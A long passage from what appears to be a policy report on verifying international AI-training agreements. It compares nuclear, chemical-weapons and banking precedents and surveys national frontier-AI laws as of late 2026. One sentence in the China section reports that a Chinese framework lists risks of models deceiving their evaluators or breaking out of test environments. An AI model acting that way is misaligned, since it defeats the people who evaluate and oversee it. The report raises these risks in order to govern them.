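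A state's protocol normally enters into force only once the state has told the IAEA that it has met its own legal requirements. A state that isn't legally ready is therefore not yet in breach, which avoids the problem the United States had with the CWC. But inspectors get none of the new powers until the protocol is in force. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998, Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, and the protocol entered into force in January 2009. The 15 countries then in the European Union signed in September 1998, and their protocols entered into force in April 2004.

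The wait mattered little in Belgium or the United States, where nobody was looking for a secret bomb programme, but it mattered a great deal in Iran. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily, without ratifying it, until February 2006. After that, inspectors could still visit declared sites such as the enrichment plant at Natanz, under Iran's older safeguards agreement, and measure the uranium there to confirm that declared material was where it should be. But they lost the access to other locations and the reports on centrifuge manufacturing that the protocol had provided. Even with the protocol, the IAEA had not been able to rule out undeclared material or activities in Iran, and without it the agency had less chance of doing so.

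Under an AI agreement, inspectors in that position could check the computation at a declared data centre but would have no right to look for undeclared ones. An agreement modelled on the protocol would have fewer states in breach than one modelled on the CWC, but a government that wanted to hide a training run could sign and then delay passing the necessary law.

### An order to legislate

The Security Council can bind every member of the United Nations, including those that have not joined a particular treaty. It used this power in April 2004, soon after a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed. Resolution 1540 requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private individuals and groups that try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A committee of the Council collects reports from governments and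 matches those that need help with those that offer it. The committee has no inspectors, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing.

The order requires states, among other things, to ban chemical weapons by law, so the CWC figures give a rough idea of how far it worked. In 2025, 21 years later, 40 of the CWC's 193 parties had still not reported a full prohibition on chemical weapons, and 43 had not reported full penalties. Nearly all of them are UN members, so they are bound by the Council's order as well as the treaty. The order may have led some states to legislate sooner, but it could not give the others the drafters, officials and parliamentary time they lacked.

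A Security Council resolution on AI training, similar to Resolution 1540, would bind states that had not joined the agreement, which no treaty can do. The United States and China would each have to vote for it or abstain, since both have a veto. It would also have to cover governments' own projects, because Resolution 1540 is about private actors and a state may run its own training.

### Whether verification survived

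Chemical inspections continued even though some parties lacked the required laws. In 2018 the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections (OPCW 2019), and its inspections of all kinds that year took place in just 45 states. Most parties have no plant worth inspecting. The 27 states that reported no laws in 2025 include Tuvalu, Haiti and Chad, and none of them is a large chemical producer. China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States all report full coverage of the initial measures. This may suggest that missing laws do little damage as long as the states with large chemical industries have theirs.

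The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. By the end of 2002 almost every party had made its initial declaration, but a year later only about a third reported full laws, so many must have declared without them. That is easy for a government with nothing to report, and only 60 parties had declared any chemical industry activity covered by the treaty. But a government that can't compel companies to answer can't be sure it has nothing to report. The OPCW was concerned that some states had not found all their declarable plants, and from mid-2001 it sent governments information from public sources about industries on their own territory.

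Syria, also among the 27, did have something to inspect. In 2018 the OPCW spent 1,395 inspector days on work related to Syria, about a fifth of its total that year. OPCW staff said for years that they could not consider the country's initial declaration accurate and complete. A better statute would not have helped, because the government was concealing its own programme. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021 and restored them only in July 2026, under a new government, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

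The better precedent for AI is the United States between 1997 and 2000. It had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention with a very large chemical industry but no law opening that industry to inspection, and the OPCW carried out no routine inspections there for three years. Other governments tolerated this partly because few people believed that American companies were secretly making nerve gas. Governments would make an AI agreement because they do worry about what the leading companies are building. If one of the main states hosting those companies joined without the necessary laws, the other parties could not check the activity that had led them to negotiate, no matter how many smaller parties had passed such laws.

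Under an AI agreement, the gaps in national law might also do more harm than they have under the CWC. A chemical industry takes decades to build, and a country that has one usually has the engineers and officials to regulate it. A data centre can be built in a year or two wherever there is land, power and a supply of chips. Iceland and Kuwait are among the 36 states with only partial chemical laws, and those gaps have done the CWC little harm. But both countries have the cheap energy that data-centre developers look for, and either could become a significant host before its parliament had debated a bill to carry out the agreement. If companies also chose sites to avoid inspection, computing would move towards the states without such laws.

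Lost time is also harder to make up in AI. Once the American rules were in place, companies had to send in the declarations they had missed for 1997, 1998 and 1999, and inspectors could still visit the plants. In the same three years, the company with 20,000 H100s could have completed nine runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP, one after another. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would find the chips, but they could reconstruct the runs only if the company had kept its logs, and the weights could already have been copied to unknown locations.

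## Which states have frontier AI laws today, and what powers do they give?

No government has yet passed a law designed to control AI training. Existing laws mostly apply when a company releases a model, or require it to publish a plan for managing the risks. A state can therefore have an AI law and still lack the laws it needs to carry out a training agreement.

The table compares the main jurisdictions as of early December 2026, or as of the date in the first column where one is given. It leaves out general powers, such as export controls, that a government might also use on a data centre.

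| Jurisdiction | Duty to report large runs | Government access to information | Inspection on site | Power to halt training | Power to share findings abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, for models meant for the EU market | Documents, source code, weights | No right to enter premises | No, but can keep a model off the market | With foreign regulators, under confidentiality arrangements |
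| United States (federal) | No | Voluntary | No | No | No AI-specific power |
| California | No | Risk summaries, incident reports | No | No | None known |
| New York (from January 2027) | No | Incident reports | No | No | None known |
| Illinois | No | Incident reports; outside evaluators required | No | No | None known |
| China | No | Training data and algorithms of public services | No AI-specific right to enter data centres | No, but can hold up a public launch | Restricted by data law |
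| South Korea (January 2026) | Risk results only, above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Documents, if officials suspect a breach | Yes, if officials suspect a breach | Only if the company breaks another duty | None known |
| Japan (2025) | No | Requests without penalties | No | No | None known |
| United Kingdom | No | Voluntary | No | No | None known |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India (2025) | No | No AI-specific power | No | No | None known |

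The strongest law, the European Union's, covers only a small share of the computing power used for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States, which has no federal law on frontier AI, hosted about 75% of the computing power in a sample of large AI clusters. China hosted about 15%, and all other countries, including the whole European Union, shared the remaining 10%. These shares are rough, because the sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and companies have built a great deal since.

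### The European Union

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the most capable models through its AI Office. *Article 51* sets the threshold for these models at $10^{25}$ FLOP, which the Commission can change without a new act. Under *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

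The Commission's guidelines tell companies to estimate the compute before pre-training begins, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. If the company with 20,000 H100s claims that it didn't foresee the size of its run, it passes $10^{25}$ FLOP on day 12 and has until day 26 to send the notice. By then, the run is more than a fifth of the way to $10^{26}$ FLOP. The notice would be late, but no other law in the table would produce one.

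The guidelines let a company estimate compute from the chips it used, as in the formula $N \times R \times u \times t$, or from the model's design. For most current models, the second method gives about six operations per weight per token of training data (a token is a word or part of one). The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. A company could therefore honestly estimate a run of $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ and not report it.

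Companies may also leave out failed experiments and the computation used to test a model. These exclusions make sense for judging a model's capability, but they would complicate verification. Inspectors who estimated how much computation the chips could have done would find more than the company had declared, even if it had followed the rules. An agreement would need a separate count of all the computation the chips did.

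The larger problem is that the act regulates products. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, its rules bind any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A laboratory in California must report a training run in Texas if it plans to sell the model in Paris. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trained a model in Finland purely for its own research would probably have no obligations to the Commission. The act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it probably would not cover a defence ministry's own project either.

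The Commission has strong powers over the models it covers. It can demand documents, and under *Article 92* it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets evaluators ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what they tested.

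The source code and internal records could help an inspector, since they might show how a model was trained. But the evaluators examine a model that the Commission already knows about, and neither text lets them enter a building and count chips. EU law can provide a right of entry. The Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, lets the Commission inspect a company's premises.

The Commission also lacks a clear power to stop a training run. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The July regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases, "including" keeping a model off the market. A lawyer could argue that "including" leaves room for an order to stop training, but the company would surely contest it. If the Commission only blocked sales, the company could still use the weights internally or sell access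 elsewhere.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. A new laboratory with investors but no revenue would face at most €15 million. It could treat that as a minor expense if it were buying 20,000 H100s, which cost roughly $600 million at the 2025 price.

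In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says its AI Office intends to hold technical talks with companies first and keep its formal powers in reserve. Limited staff may leave the office little choice for now. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

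The EU is also the only jurisdiction in the table whose law expressly allows regulators to send confidential findings abroad. Article 78 of the act lets the Commission exchange such information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it. An international secretariat is not a foreign regulator, so an agreement would probably need a new provision.

### The United States

The US Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Federal officials test some models before release, but only with the companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI cannot license models or control their release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models'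 hacking abilities and encourages companies to voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release, when training is already over.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that it is legally unenforceable. An auditor with good access might well learn about a large training run, but no statute would require the auditor to report it to the government, and no court could fine a company for dismissing the auditor.

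Even without an AI statute, the US government can evidently put heavy pressure on a company. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Other governments could not base an agreement on this kind of pressure, because they could not know when Washington would use it or whether a court would allow it.

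The Defense Production Act of 1950 might supply one of the missing powers, the power to require reports on large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order based its reporting rule on the act, and another president could try the same without new legislation. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on whether the act authorizes such a rule.

### California, New York and Illinois

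According to ARI, three states had passed frontier AI laws by August 2026. The first was California's S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model before release, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains.

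The risk assessments come closest to what a training agreement needs. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (S.B. 53), large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. State officials can therefore learn about unreleased models. But the company writes the summary, which does not have to include the size or location of the training run.

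New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its final version has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Lawmakers removed the whistleblower protections before the act became law, so an engineer who knows about an undeclared training run would have to rely on other laws for protection.

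Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws in requiring companies to hire outside evaluators. Both of those states considered this requirement but dropped it after industry opposition, according to CSIS. Outside evaluators could help with verification, but their job under S.B. 315 is to assess safety, and a company could pass while running a cluster its evaluator doesn't know about.

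The revenue test in California and New York would be a serious gap under an agreement. A laboratory with ten billion dollars from investors and few customers could train a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP and escape the main duties. The high compute threshold also limits which models are covered. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, listed three models above $10^{26}$ FLOP and around fifteen between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$. Lowering the threshold from the American $10^{26}$ to the European $10^{25}$ would cover about six times as many of the listed models. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep these figures secret.

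California came closer to an enabling law in 2024. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have required companies that rent out large clusters to check who their customers were and what they were doing. This second duty would have given officials information about the hardware, which none of the current laws provides. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. No newer bill that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown duty. CSIS also found that European lawmakers, even those who wanted the strictest rules, had never considered mandatory shutdown or duties on computing providers.

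The state laws may not last. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace them with a lighter national law, and in December 2025 it ordered a task force to challenge them in court. If a national law cancelled them without adding new powers, American officials would know less about frontier training than they do now.

ARI has proposed a national law that would do the opposite. It would cover developers that have started or finished a run of at least $10^{26}$ FLOP and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Federal examiners would inspect their practices from the outset. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. This is close to the stop order a training agreement would need, but the court would require substantial evidence of severe harm, present or imminent. If an undeclared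 run breached the agreement but showed no sign of danger, the judge would have to let it continue.

### China

China's binding rules apply mainly to services. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file details with regulators before launch. Regulators can also examine the company's training data, data labelling and algorithms, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026. They can therefore review how a company trained its model after the fact. But the rules have no compute threshold, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

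The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, deals more directly with frontier risks. It lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law, and it gives outside evaluators no right to monitor training.

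China may need a statute less than other countries do, because a large Chinese company would be unlikely to refuse a direct instruction from a ministry. But other governments could not tell from published law whether the ministry had given the instruction, and they would have to trust it to pass on what it learned. Asia Society also finds that China has no agency with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models, so it is uncertain which office would act as the national authority.

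Sharing evidence would also be difficult. China's 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If officials applied the same rule to an international secretariat, a company in Shanghai would need permission before showing inspectors a training log.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

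South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the table whose AI law lets officials enter a company's premises. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company must assess and reduce the risks of any system trained with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP throughout the system's life, and send the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send officials into the company's offices and order the company to stop the breach.

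These powers are weaker than they look. The act doesn't forbid large training runs or require notice of them, so an order to stop one would have to rest on some other breach, such as a missing risk assessment. The maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Still, South Korea would need less new law than most states. The act already has a threshold, a responsible ministry and a right of entry, and parliament could add a duty to declare training runs.

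Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act sets no penalties for those that don't. Large Japanese firms usually follow official advice, so this may work well enough domestically, but a foreign company renting machines in Japan could decline to follow it.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill to create one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, including some before release, but needs the companies' consent. The UK can send inspectors into a chemical plant under the 1996 act, but a data centre operator could legally ignore a written request to disclose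 what it was training. A cyber security bill introduced in November 2025 would put large data centres under a regulator for the first time, but it deals with hacking and outages and would not require operators to report what they compute.

### Hosts without a frontier law

The least regulated computing capacity may soon be in countries that have few frontier developers but plenty of energy, land or money. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The UAE had no frontier AI law at the time. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, one gigawatt would supply about 700,000 of them. Running at half their peak rate, they would perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in under four days.

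India and Malaysia are also building data centres quickly. Google announced a $15 billion data-centre project in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam in October 2025. The following month, India's government published AI guidelines that relied on existing laws, and it saw no immediate need for a separate AI law. Malaysia, where developers have built a large group of data centres in the state of Johor, was preparing an AI bill in late 2025. Any of these countries may have passed a law since, but one that followed the usual pattern would cover released models and not training.

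Malaysia has one useful power, which is over chip exports. Since July 2025, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced American AI chips from the country has needed a permit and has had to give the government 30 days' notice. Officials therefore know about some of the chips that leave, which is part of what a chip register would show, but they have no general record of the chips that stay or what their owners do with them.

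A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would give up some of the state's authority over data centres. It would allow "data embassies", which are centres on Saudi soil that operate partly or wholly under another country's law. A foreign government could keep its data there and have its own courts decide who may see it. If Saudi Arabia enacted the draft and later joined a training agreement, it might pass every law on the list and still have no right to send inspectors into some of the largest data centres in its territory.

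## Why did international banking standards take hold unevenly?

National AI laws differ partly because governments have no agreed standard to copy. Banking supervisors have had one since 1988, without a treaty. More than 100 countries have adopted at least part of it, though some adopted it late and others changed it to suit their own banks. The history of banking standards therefore shows how far soft law can spread, and how much outsiders can learn about a country's compliance by reading its rules.

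### The committee and the capital ratio

In June 1974, German officials closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day and were still waiting in New York for the dollars it owed them. Within months, the central bank governors of the leading Western economies and Japan set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its 45 members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions.

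The Committee has no legal power. Its members agree on a standard by consensus, and each jurisdiction then writes it into its own law or regulations. A member that fails to do so breaks a promise to the other members but does not violate a treaty, whereas the same failure under the Chemical Weapons Convention would.

The Committee's main standard concerns capital, which is roughly the money that shareholders have put into a bank plus the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The standard sets a minimum for this ratio:

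$$\text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

Risk weights make safe assets count for less. For example, a hypothetical bank has $100 million of assets, funded with $94 million of deposits and other borrowing and $6 million of capital. This example uses the weights from the first Basel standard.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
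| Government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Home loans | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Company loans | $40 million | 100% | $40 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $60 million |

The ratio is 6/60, or 10%, which is above the 8% minimum. If companies default on $2 million of loans and the bank writes them off, capital falls to $4 million, weighted assets fall to $58 million, and the ratio drops to 6.9%. The bank must then raise more capital or shrink. But if it keeps the bad loans on its books at full value, it will still report 10%.

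### From Basel I to Basel III

In August 1982, Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts, and large American banks faced heavy losses across Latin America. The following year Congress told US regulators to strengthen banks' capital and to press other countries to do the same. American bankers worried about Japanese banks, which could lend more cheaply because they held less capital. Capital is an expensive way to fund a loan because shareholders expect higher returns than depositors.

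Talks in the Committee moved slowly until January 1987, when American and British regulators announced a joint standard. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, and the two countries could have applied their standard to any bank that operated there. Japan soon agreed to negotiate. The Committee published its first standard, Basel I, in July 1988, and gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio of 8%. In a concession that mainly helped Japan, it let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as capital. Much of that capital vanished when the Tokyo stock market collapsed after 1989.

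Basel I was only about 30 pages, and the Basel Committee wrote it for internationally active banks in a dozen countries. Most of the governments that later copied it had no obligation to. But a bank from a country with weak or unfamiliar rules could find it harder to borrow abroad or open a branch in London. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also encouraged adoption. Many governments applied the standard to purely domestic banks as well.

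The standard's simplicity let banks take more risk without holding more capital, because a loan to a failing company had the same 100% weight as a loan to a very safe one. Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own models if supervisors approved. The European Union applied Basel II to all its banks. The United States required it only for its largest banks, which were still preparing for it when the 2008 financial crisis began.

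The crisis showed that many banks had too little capital, and Basel III (2010) required them to hold more capital of better quality. A final package in 2017 limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. The Committee also rewrote the rules on bonds, shares and derivatives that banks hold for trading, in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Members were supposed to apply all this from January 2023, but the United States, the EU and the UK missed the date.

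### How the Committee graded its members

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has checked whether its members' rules match its standard, through a mutual evaluation called the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), its review of the EU, explains the method. A Canadian official led a team of six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They compared EU law with 14 components of the standard and estimated how much each difference changed the capital ratios of a sample of 20 banks. If the effect was uncertain, the EU had to show that it was small. The EU could not offset a weak rule in one area with a strict one in another.

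The team could give four grades. Rules are "compliant" if they meet every minimum provision and have no differences that matter, and "largely compliant" if they have only minor gaps with a limited effect. They are "materially non-compliant" if they miss key provisions or could materially change capital ratios. They are "non-compliant" if the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard, or if the differences could severely affect capital ratios and financial stability or fair competition between countries.

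On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published its grades for the EU and the United States. The American figures come from its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014).

| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

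Every other member reviewed by then, including Brazil, China and Singapore, had been rated "compliant", according to *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The jurisdictions with the most influence over the standard had therefore followed it least closely, at least on paper.

The EU got its lowest grade on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that a contract loses value because the other party looks less likely to pay. EU law exempted contracts with several types of customer from this requirement.

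Another departure was a discount on small-business lending. EU law multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized firms by 0.7619. If all the company loans in the example bank went to such firms, they would count as $30.5 million instead of $40 million. The bank's ratio would rise from 10% to 11.9% with the same loans and capital. EU officials told the assessors that they had introduced the discount because of local economic conditions.

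The EU accepted that its derivatives rule differed from the standard. But that September the Committee had decided to rewrite the standard's rule, and EU officials thought it made little sense to change the law before they knew the result. They also objected to a requirement on banks' insurance subsidiaries. The requirement came from an answer to a "frequently asked question" that the Committee published in December 2011, six months after the European Commission had drafted its legislation. The assessors replied that the answer was agreed policy and members had to follow it.

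The EU also had to apply the rules more widely than most members did. Only nine of its 28 states belonged to the Committee, but its law covered all 28 and about 8,000 banks, many of them small and local. Much of that law was a regulation, which binds banks directly without any national statute. The 19 states outside the Committee therefore received Basel III through EU law, and none of them could delay the main rules by failing to legislate. But the rules had to be acceptable to a much larger group of governments.

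The gaps between US rules and the Basel standard were in securitisation (bundling loans and selling them to investors) and in the simpler method for trading risk. The Basel standard used credit ratings in both areas, and a 2010 US law stops regulators from relying on them, which probably explains part of the difference.

The reviews led to some changes. The EU corrected several problems during its review, and the Basel Committee reported that many other members had amended their rules. But the EU kept its derivatives exemptions and its small-business discount, and in 2019 it extended the discount to larger loans. A bad grade carried no penalty, and governments seem to have fixed the gaps that cost their banks little to close while keeping some of those their banks valued most.

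### The final rules in late 2026

The United States has still not finished its version of the final Basel III package. In 2023 regulators proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The banks persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. The law firm Debevoise (2026) calls the reaction a "significant backlash".

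In March 2026 the regulators tried again, with a proposal that would lower large banks' capital requirements by about 4.8%. It would also raise the threshold for the full rules from $100 billion to $700 billion, leaving far fewer banks subject to them, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Combined with other recent changes, the proposal would cut required Tier 1 capital, the kind that best absorbs losses, by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*.

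Michael Barr, who led the 2023 effort and still sits on the Federal Reserve's board, opposed the new proposal and warned that it would make the financial system riskier. His successor as head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress she expected to complete the rules soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), published on 1 December. The Turkish magazine Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor* reports that she also acknowledged that more than ten years had passed since the basic standards were agreed.

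The EU has applied all of the Basel III rules except those on trading since January 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. It had already postponed the trading rules by two years, the most its law allowed. In June 2026 the Commission adopted a softer version for 2027 to 2029, with a multiplier that cancels out any increase in a bank's capital requirements from the change. The European Parliament and the member states had up to six months to object.

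In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission was also working on permanent changes, which it said should keep competition with American banks fair. The changes were still unsettled on 3 December, when Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, expected the Commission to drop one of the planned concessions.

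In the UK, most of the package takes effect in January 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, will wait until January 2028 to apply the rules for banks that measure trading risk with their own models. It has proposed relaxing some of those rules first.

### Copying the leading financial centre

The political scientist Beth Simmons offered an explanation for this kind of uneven adoption in 2001. Her model, as summarised by James and Quaglia (2023) in *Why are international standards not set?*, begins with a new rule in the leading financial centre, the United States. The outcome depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether they harm the United States if they don't.

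If other countries gain by copying a US rule and would do harm by refusing, the rule spreads largely through market pressure. If they would rather not copy it but their refusal does harm, the United States has to apply political pressure, as it did over money laundering. If their refusal does no real harm, the United States has little reason to seek an international standard, though they may still copy the rule for their own benefit.

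Basel I fits the model fairly well. Thinly capitalised Japanese banks took business from American ones and could have spread losses abroad if they failed, so the United States had a reason to act. Countries whose banks borrowed or opened branches abroad gained from having a capital ratio that foreigners recognised. But it took more than market pressure to get Japan to negotiate. It also took a joint announcement by the American and British governments, which controlled access to New York and London.

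The 2014 grades fit the model less well. The EU departed from the standard in ways that helped its own banks, and seems to have suffered little for it. One reason may be its size, since EU banks held 52% of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee, and foreign investors could hardly avoid them all. James and Quaglia similarly criticise the model for having one dominant centre, when the EU has become a second and China is becoming more important.

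By 2026 other governments were again following the United States, this time towards weaker rules. In *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, The Standard reports that the Commission wanted to see how the United States and Britain would apply the trading rules before choosing a long-term approach. The PRA gave much the same reason for its own delay. In Canada and Switzerland, where the rules already apply, Bank of Montreal and UBS think their regulators could still follow the softer American rules, according to Wood (2026) in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*.

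This is consistent with Simmons's model, which doesn't require the leader's rule to be strict. Governments also seem most reluctant to act alone where business can most easily move abroad. The EU went ahead with the rest of the package without waiting for the United States, but it delayed the rules on trading, where its banks compete with American ones for the same customers. The PRA likewise pointed to the "very international nature" of trading.

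### Compliance on paper

Simmons explains why a government adopts a rule, but a government can adopt a rule without enforcing it. In *Governing Finance* (2008), Andrew Walter studied this problem in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The IMF and foreign investors wanted these countries to adopt international standards quickly, but many local banks and companies could not afford to follow them. Walter called the result "mock compliance", meaning that a government passes the rules but officials and firms then act in ways that defeat the rules' purpose.

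Pretended compliance with an international standard is likely when real compliance is both expensive for firms and hard for outsiders to observe. Firms would otherwise have little reason to resist the standard, or investors and foreign governments would notice the pretence. Governments tend to follow standards for publishing economic statistics, which cost private firms little and let anyone check whether the figures have appeared. Bank supervision is much more vulnerable to pretence, because only someone who examines individual loans can tell whether a bank is hiding its losses.

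In the earlier example, the bank with $2 million of bad loans has a true ratio of 6.9%, below the 8% minimum. If the supervisor enforces the rule, the bank has to find new shareholders or cut its lending, perhaps during a recession. If the supervisor lets the bank treat the loans as sound, the bank reports 10%, nobody abroad can easily tell, and the government can still truthfully say that it has adopted the minimum.

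The EU's departures from the standard in 2014 were not mock compliance, because the EU wrote them into published law, where the assessors found them. Walter's account may help explain this openness. European courts and supervisors would probably have enforced a strict rule, so the EU had to change the text of the law to spare the banks. A government with more control over its supervisors can instead copy the standard word for word and tell them to be lenient.

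This makes the clean grades of other members hard to interpret. The Committee did not examine supervision for these grades, so Brazil, China and Singapore would each have received the same grade whether it supervised banks strictly or had adopted the rules only on paper. The grades therefore can't confirm or refute Walter's theory.

### Standards with little in them

A standard can also be so weak that governments comply with it without changing much. James and Quaglia studied this in shadow banking, which is lending and investing by firms that are not banks, such as investment funds. They sort outcomes by whether the major powers agree among themselves and whether the international regulatory bodies agree among themselves.

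No international standard emerges when governments are divided and regulators are too. Technology companies such as Google and Alibaba offer payments and other financial services, and European officials wanted international rules for them. The United States and China, home to the largest of these companies, resisted. Bank supervisors, securities regulators and data-protection agencies also could not agree on who should be in charge, and the effort produced little beyond general statements.

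Standards are "non-agreed" when the leading governments want a rule but the regulators disagree about it. After the 2008 crisis, these governments supported special rules for financial firms whose failure could damage the whole system. Bank regulators thought the rules should cover very large investment funds. Securities regulators, who supervised the funds, disagreed and sided with the industry. One person interviewed for the study called this alliance a "pincer movement" against the bank regulators. The two groups of regulators drafted detailed proposals and then shelved them.

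When regulators broadly agree but the major powers do not, the resulting standard is symbolic. This happened with money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time. Many promise a fixed price per share, so when a fund takes losses, the investors who leave first are paid in full at the expense of the rest. France and the UK wanted strict limits on fixed prices, while Ireland, Luxembourg and China defended their funds, and the American industry defeated reforms at home. In 2012 securities regulators published 15 principles that let each country choose between floating prices and other safeguards, so a country could comply while barely changing its rules.

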